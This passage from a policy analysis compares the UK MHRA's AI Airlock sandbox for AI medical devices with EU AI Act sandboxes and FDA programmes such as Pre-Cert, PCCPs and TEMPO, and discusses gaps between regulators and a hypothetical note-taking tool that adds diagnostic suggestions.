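The same problem affects tools that clinicians already use. HTN reported that, under recent MHRA guidance, ambient voice products are not medical devices if they are intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. TORTUS AI found that with its product's safeguards switched off, 39% of real-world notes contained material that took the product beyond its intended purpose. A similar tool outside device law could have the same fault, and its maker would have no duty under that law to look for it. The guidance asks users to think carefully about safe deployment.

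England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has opened a patient safety investigation into these tools in hospitals. Its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, said in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) that use of the technology was accelerating while people did not fully understand its safety implications.

General-purpose models create a different difficulty, because a company that builds a language model with no medical purpose in mind is not making a medical device. The duties fall on the firm that builds a device with the model. Developers in phase 2 told the MHRA that outside models can change a product's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace to any single update. NHS England's work on discharge summaries suggested that switching to a new model from the same family might count as a minor change, and switching to one that reasons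 differently as a major change.

The MHRA can expect the device maker to test again after a change to the underlying model. Device law gives it no comparable power over the model's developer, who may know much more about what changed and why. A small health company may be unable to get that information by contract either.

### One faulty note, several regulators

Suppose an AI tool records that a patient has an allergy nobody mentioned. If the tool is a medical device, the MHRA is concerned with how its maker controls that risk. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects care providers in England, looks at whether the hospital keeps accurate records. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which also requires personal data to be accurate. NICE may have assessed whether the tool was worth using, and an NHS organisation will have bought it and trained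 the staff.

A device could perform as its manufacturer promised and still put the hospital using it in breach of the law. In the pilot, the MHRA noted that a manufacturer could treat a certain rate of hallucinations as part of its product's stated performance. But once those errors enter a medical record, they may breach the hospital's separate duty to keep accurate records.

Responsibility for monitoring is just as unclear. Manufacturers and healthcare providers in the pilot each complained that the other did not engage enough. When a dashboard flags a problem, both may see it without knowing who should act. Some causes of problems are also beyond a manufacturer's control, such as the fatigue that contributed to over-reliance in the Newton's Tree project. The MHRA can ask a manufacturer for a clearer warning or a better interface, but it cannot increase the number of radiologists.

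The government has acknowledged some of these limits. The Regulatory Horizons Council wanted hospitals and manufacturers to agree, before deployment, how they would handle safety problems and the withdrawal of a device. The minister, Merron, replied that such agreements belonged in procurement requirements, not in device regulations. She also said that much of the council's proposal for improving AI performance inside the NHS fell outside the MHRA's remit.

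The MHRA, NICE, the CQC and the Health Research Authority (HRA) already run a joint advice service on AI and digital regulation. The MHRA's three partners in that service and the ICO also had representatives on the Airlock's phase 2 expert committee. But the pilot concentrated on device law because the MHRA could change it quickly, and some of the Nottingham team's interviewees wanted other regulators more closely involved. The Airlock has therefore produced much better evidence about gaps within the MHRA's remit than about gaps between regulators.

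HTN reported that the National Commission had proposed a "shared-responsibility model", in which contracts would set out what the manufacturer and the healthcare provider must each do. DHSC would help providers check whether they were ready to use AI, and would bring health organisations together to make sure that patients could get redress. The research regulator asked for greater clarity about when AI work counts as research (HRA, 2026).

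This depends on the NHS having people to do the work. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, said that NHS capacity would be "the real test" (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The Health Foundation is a charity that carried out research for the Commission.

### Would a general AI law close the gaps?

Critics of the sector-based approach blame these problems on its design. They argue that if each regulator covers only its own field, some products will fall between fields, and some regulators will lack the powers or staff to deal with the products they do cover. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, argued in 2023 that AI was unregulated or only partly regulated in large parts of the UK economy. The Joint Committee on Human Rights made a similar case this year when it asked for an AI bill and a new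 regulator.

Ministers reply that existing law already covers most of the risks. Merron said this about AI medical devices in 2025, and agreed that the framework should be "legislatively light". But in the National Commission's call for evidence, 73% of respondents thought the framework insufficient for safety and performance, 61% thought the clinical evidence requirements insufficient, and 65% wanted more done on post-market surveillance. The respondents chose to take part, so they may be unusually dissatisfied, and many of them could want better device law but no general AI statute.

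A stronger argument for the sector approach is that regulating AI takes sector expertise. A general law could require every AI product to be safe and transparent, but people who know medicine and device law would still have to decide whether a chatbot that explains a low haemoglobin result is giving a diagnosis. A new AI regulator would need to hire such people, probably from the same small pool as the MHRA.

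The Airlock's cases suggest that a horizontal law would help with some gaps much more than others. It could require developers of general-purpose models to give information to the companies that build on them, which no single sector regulator is well placed to arrange. It could also set minimum duties for products like Nu, so that less would depend on whether they count as medical devices. But it would do little for a hospital with tired staff and no clear procedure for responding to an alert. A horizontal law would not have to replace sector regulators, since Parliament could legislate for model developers and leave the MHRA in charge of devices.

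### An unusually well-placed regulator

The MHRA also has an advantage that many UK regulators lack. Higher-risk devices need a certificate before sale, which gives firms a strong reason to seek its advice. Neither the ICO nor the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law, has a similar pre-sale check for most AI products. A company can, for example, sell software that ranks job applicants without a certificate from either.

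A regulator can run a sandbox without controlling entry to the market, as the ICO has done for years, but it is then harder to act on the findings. The MHRA can turn a finding into something that assessors check before a higher-risk product goes on sale, while the ICO must mostly rely on guidance and on action against organisations that break the rules. The MHRA also works alongside the NHS, a dominant buyer that can demand evidence through its contracts even where device law does not apply. Recruitment software has no equivalent buyer acting for most British employers.

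In other respects the MHRA is the weaker regulator. The ICO can already impose large fines, whereas the National Commission had to recommend financial penalties for device manufacturers that break the law. Giving every regulator a sandbox would not change these differences in legal power.

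## How the Airlock compares with EU sandboxes and FDA programmes

The Airlock offers firms advice but no relief from medical device law. The EU and the US have gone further. The EU has written sandboxes into its AI Act, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, has tried three ways of adapting its rules to software.

| Programme | Legal basis | What a participant can gain | Where the findings go |
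|---|---|---|---|
| AI Airlock | The MHRA's existing functions | Advice and a report | MHRA guidance and proposals for new law |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Articles 57 to 59 of the Act | Protection from some fines, and a report that assessors must consider | National authorities and, in part, the European Commission |
| FDA Pre-Cert pilot, 2017 to 2022 | The FDA's existing powers | The prospect of a shorter review for trusted developers | An FDA report that found a need for new law |
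| US change control plans | A 2022 statute | Freedom to make agreed updates without a new submission | No separate route, because this is a permanent rule |
| FDA TEMPO pilot | The FDA's discretion over enforcement | Use with patients before authorisation | Performance data for the FDA |

None of these programmes protects a firm from claims by patients harmed by its product. They differ in what they offer firms and in how much of it exists in practice.

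### What the AI Act offers on paper

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, which it may share with other states. A firm agrees a plan with the national authority, then develops and tests its system under supervision for a limited time before selling it. The plan can include testing in real-world conditions. The authority can suspend the work if it finds a significant risk that the firm cannot reduce.

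At the end of an EU sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the participating firm did and the results. Article 57, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, requires notified bodies, the EU's equivalent of Approved Bodies, to take this report "positively into account" so that they can speed up their assessment "to a reasonable extent". The participating firm must still pass that assessment. Approved Bodies have no equivalent legal duty to consider an Airlock report.

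The Airlock is more open, however. The MHRA publishes its participants' case studies, so competitors can learn from them. In the EU, the Commission may see an exit report only if the firm agrees, and the report can be published only if both the firm and the authority agree, according to the text of the Act published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

A participant that follows the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines under the Act but remains liable for damage to third parties, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) explains. The protection also covers fines under other laws if the authority responsible for those laws helped supervise the project and gave guidance on them. A device maker would therefore want its device regulator to take part.

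Small firms can join EU sandboxes free of charge, apart from any exceptional costs. Article 59 of the EU AI Act also lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the project serves an important public interest, such as detecting disease. They must keep the data secure and delete it afterwards. Being able to reuse data could help a small company a great deal, since the Airlock pilot left applicants to find their own.

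Article 60 covers real-world testing outside a sandbox. The firm needs an approved plan and the informed consent of the people involved, and it must be possible to disregard or reverse the system's outputs. A test can last six months, with one extension of the same length. Until this year the article applied only to the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a regulation that amends the Act, extended it to several kinds of regulated product, including medical devices.

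When the Commission proposed this change, the law firm DLA Piper expected it to help device makers gather evidence before sale. That may be optimistic, because the amendment leaves other testing laws in place. A maker that wants to try an uncertified device on patients must still follow the device rules on clinical investigations.

### Few working sandboxes

The original deadline for national sandboxes was 2 August 2026, and most countries were going to miss it. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had a sandbox running, five other states were building theirs, and 16 had not announced any plans. The number running was still one in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The Future of Life Institute had described Denmark's sandbox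 as operational a year earlier, so the count depends on what qualifies, but it is low either way.

The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reported that the Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, just before the old deadline.

Spain's sandbox began hosting 12 high-risk systems in 2025, the same number as the Airlock admitted over two rounds. Marcelin notes that the Spanish AI agency, AESIA, used this experience to publish compliance guidelines that December. The MHRA finished its pilot in March 2025 and is still working on its guidance. AESIA arguably had the easier job, since it was explaining a new statute written for AI, while the MHRA has to work out how regulations from 2002 apply. But the Airlock's lack of legal effects does not explain the MHRA's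 delay, because an agency can publish guidelines without the power to waive rules or fines.

The clearest example involving health products comes from Germany. In May 2025 the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks, began simulating a sandbox with a regional ministry and the federal data protection commissioner. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, the team worked through two medical AI cases. It published its final report in March 2026, along with a document setting out what the AI Act requires of AI medical devices. Because this was a simulation to prepare for a real sandbox, it resembled the Airlock more than the programme described in Article 57.

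The EU also pays for testing facilities separately from the sandboxes. One of them, TEF-Health, gives health technology firms places to test their products. The Future of Life Institute puts the funding for TEF-Health and three similar projects in other sectors at over €220 million across five years. The Airlock's first two rounds had about £2 million. The two sums pay for different things, but the Airlock has no comparable facility where it can send small firms.

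### The EU's argument over medical devices

The AI Act applies across sectors, but it relies heavily on existing product regulation. For products in Section A of its Annex I, which include medical devices, the Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside the sector's own law. A notified body checks compliance with both in one assessment. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the Commission writes similar requirements into the sector's law instead.

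In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a wider reform of device law. The move would have exempted AI devices from the Act's high-risk requirements until the Commission adopted specific rules to restore some of them. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* pointed out that no such rules had been proposed. Supporters of the move argued that two overlapping regimes raise costs and delay useful products.

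The negotiators on the Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but kept medical devices in Section A, and they postponed the high-risk rules for devices to 2 August 2028. The Commission must decide by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that it can stop applying duplicate requirements. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, said that Parliament had wanted to move the AI requirements entirely into sector law but that the Council, which represents national governments, had prevailed.

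The reform of device law has reopened the question. On 3 December 2026 Parliament's public health committee approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members sell independent testing, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the proposal would indeed mean that fewer AI-specific checks apply by default.

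The reform would also add regulatory sandboxes to device law, according to a summary by the legislative tracker BILL. If it passes in this form, the EU will treat medical AI much more as the UK does, with the device regulator in charge and a sandbox of its own. The separate EU-level sandbox that the Digital Omnibus allows would be of little use to device makers, because it is for AI systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, which include few medical devices.

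### Three American programmes

The FDA reviews many devices itself before sale, so it can change the review process more directly than the MHRA can. Even so, its legal powers limited its first attempt to do this for software.

In its Pre-Cert pilot, launched in 2017, the FDA tried to assess developers instead of single products. A company that could show good practice in areas such as patient safety, software quality and cybersecurity would get a shorter review of its software, or perhaps no review for low-risk products, and would then monitor the software's performance in use. The FDA chose nine companies: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

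The FDA concluded in its September 2022 final report that the approach would need new legislation, but Congress did not adopt the model. The existing statute regulates devices, and a developer's good record does not exempt a product from the required review. The FDA had tried to run the pilot through De Novo classification, an existing route for new types of device with low or moderate risk. But a De Novo decision creates a category that any manufacturer can use, so the FDA could not simply reserve a shorter route for companies it had vetted.

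PCCPs fared better. The FDA set out the idea for AI in a 2019 discussion paper, and in 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps staff take heart ultrasound images, with a PCCP. In December 2022 Congress added PCCPs to the main device statute, as section 515C. If the FDA approves a plan along with the device, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

In its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The UK's draft PCCP rules follow the same basic idea, but American makers have had a statutory version for almost four years.

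The FDA's TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot goes further than either. When the FDA launched it, the agency said manufacturers may ask it not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale and the rules for investigational devices, while they collect and share data on how their devices perform. Under this "enforcement discretion", the requirements remain in law, but the FDA agrees not to enforce them. TEMPO applies only to care under ACCESS, a scheme in which Medicare, the public insurer mainly for older Americans, pays for measurable improvements in chronic conditions.

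ACCESS began in July 2026, and the FDA has since named Dexcom, a maker of glucose monitors, as TEMPO's first participant. Dexcom's product uses AI to help people manage their blood sugar and to help screen for diabetes, and the FDA will keep evaluating it during the pilot. The agency plans to choose about ten US-based manufacturers in each of four clinical areas and has set no closing date for statements of interest.

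Lawyers advising possible applicants have found the terms vague. Morgan Lewis (2025) complained that the pilot lacked concrete detail about the benefits of joining. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* noted that the FDA would screen out devices with a potential for serious risk but had not defined the threshold or said how much evidence a company needs beforehand. This vagueness is harder on a start-up than on a company of Dexcom's size. But TEMPO can produce evidence about what happens to patients when a product is in use, which the Airlock's tests on past or synthetic data cannot.

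### The MHRA's work with the FDA

The MHRA is well placed to learn from these programmes. In June 2026 the MHRA and the FDA agreed to exchange staff under the Pioneer Programme. An FDA representative would work at the MHRA's London headquarters and an MHRA representative at the FDA's Maryland campus (FDA, 2026). *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* reported that in October the MHRA was still recruiting its liaison officer, so it is too early to look for results.

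Both agencies will continue to make their own decisions, but the MHRA also wants to rely more on the FDA's. If the FDA has authorised an AI device with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the MHRA will have to decide whether relying on that authorisation also means accepting the future updates the plan allows.

### A note-taking tool that starts to suggest diagnoses

Suppose a small British company sells an ambient voice tool that drafts clinical notes using another firm's language model. The company now wants the tool to list possible diagnoses for the doctor to consider, and would like to try this feature with real patients before launch.

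In the UK, the company could apply to the Airlock. MHRA staff would help it write an accurate intended purpose and work out whether the new feature puts the tool in a higher risk class. The company could run the feature on past consultations and compare its suggestions with the doctors' final diagnoses. Approved Bodies might join a workshop and explain what evidence they would expect.

The Airlock could not let doctors see the tool's suggestions while treating patients. That would require a clinical investigation, which has its own approvals. The Airlock also could not certify the tool. But if the new purpose brought in an Approved Body, the stricter treatment would benefit the company by allowing it to use a PCCP under the draft UK rules.

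In the EU, the new feature would almost certainly put the tool in class IIa or above. It would then need assessment by a notified body and would count as high-risk under the AI Act. A national sandbox could supervise the tests, possibly including a trial in a clinic if the device authority agreed. The notified body would have to consider the sandbox's exit report, and the company would pay nothing to join the sandbox.

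At present the company would struggle to find an open sandbox. Protection from AI Act fines would also be less useful than it sounds, since the high-risk rules do not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, protection from fines under device law would be more useful, but the company would get it only if the device authority took part. If a wrong suggestion harmed a patient during a trial, the company could avoid a fine but still have to pay compensation.

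In the United States, the company would first ask whether the new feature is a device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that makes recommendations to clinicians does not count as a device if the clinicians can check the basis for each recommendation themselves. A list of diagnoses might qualify for this exemption if it included the supporting passages from the consultation, but a list with no explanation probably would not, and the company would then need FDA authorisation.

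The company could not use a PCCP to add the feature, because going from taking notes to suggesting diagnoses changes the software's intended use. Once the FDA had authorised the diagnostic version, however, a PCCP could cover later updates to the language model. TEMPO comes closest to what the company wants, since it allows use with patients before authorisation, but it is for American manufacturers and the company is British. Even an American competitor would have to aim the tool at one of the chronic conditions in ACCESS, which would rule out most general consultations. Pre-Cert, had it survived, might have suited a company that updates its software often, but this one has no record in diagnostic software for the FDA to assess.

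The Airlock would therefore be the most accessible programme for this company. It would help most at the start, when the company is deciding what to build and what to claim, and least with the evidence and permissions needed to put the feature into clinics.

### What legal effects would add, and what they would cost

The MHRA could start quickly because it worked without new legal powers. By May 2026 it had completed two rounds, while most EU countries were still waiting for staff, common rules or a decision on who would be in charge. It also kept the risk to patients low, since no one acted on the outputs.

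The MHRA could easily copy part of what the EU offers by asking Approved Bodies to take Airlock reports into account, much as Article 57 requires of notified bodies. But because developers ran the Airlock's tests themselves, someone independent should check the results before a report influences certification. The MHRA would also need more staff to write reports that are more useful to firms.

Pre-Cert shows the other risk of relying on existing powers. After five years, the FDA concluded that its preferred model needed a new law, which it did not get. PCCPs succeeded partly because the FDA could try them on real devices before Congress changed the law. The MHRA has less scope for such trials because it does not certify devices itself.

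A sector regulator can run a sandbox with legal effects if its legislature gives it the power, or if it already has enough discretion over enforcement. The comparison is therefore not a test of sector-based against horizontal regulation. The United States has no general federal AI statute, yet its device regulator offers the most generous relief of the three. The EU has a horizontal law but leaves the assessment of medical AI to the notified bodies that assess other devices.

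The AI Act does add two things that device regulators cannot supply. It requires every member state to have a sandbox, including for sectors whose regulators would never have set one up. Under Article 25, it also requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk product to agree in writing to give the product's maker the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. The small company in the example has no such right in Britain, but it should have one in the EU from August 2028, unless the Commission decides that device law already provides equivalent protection.
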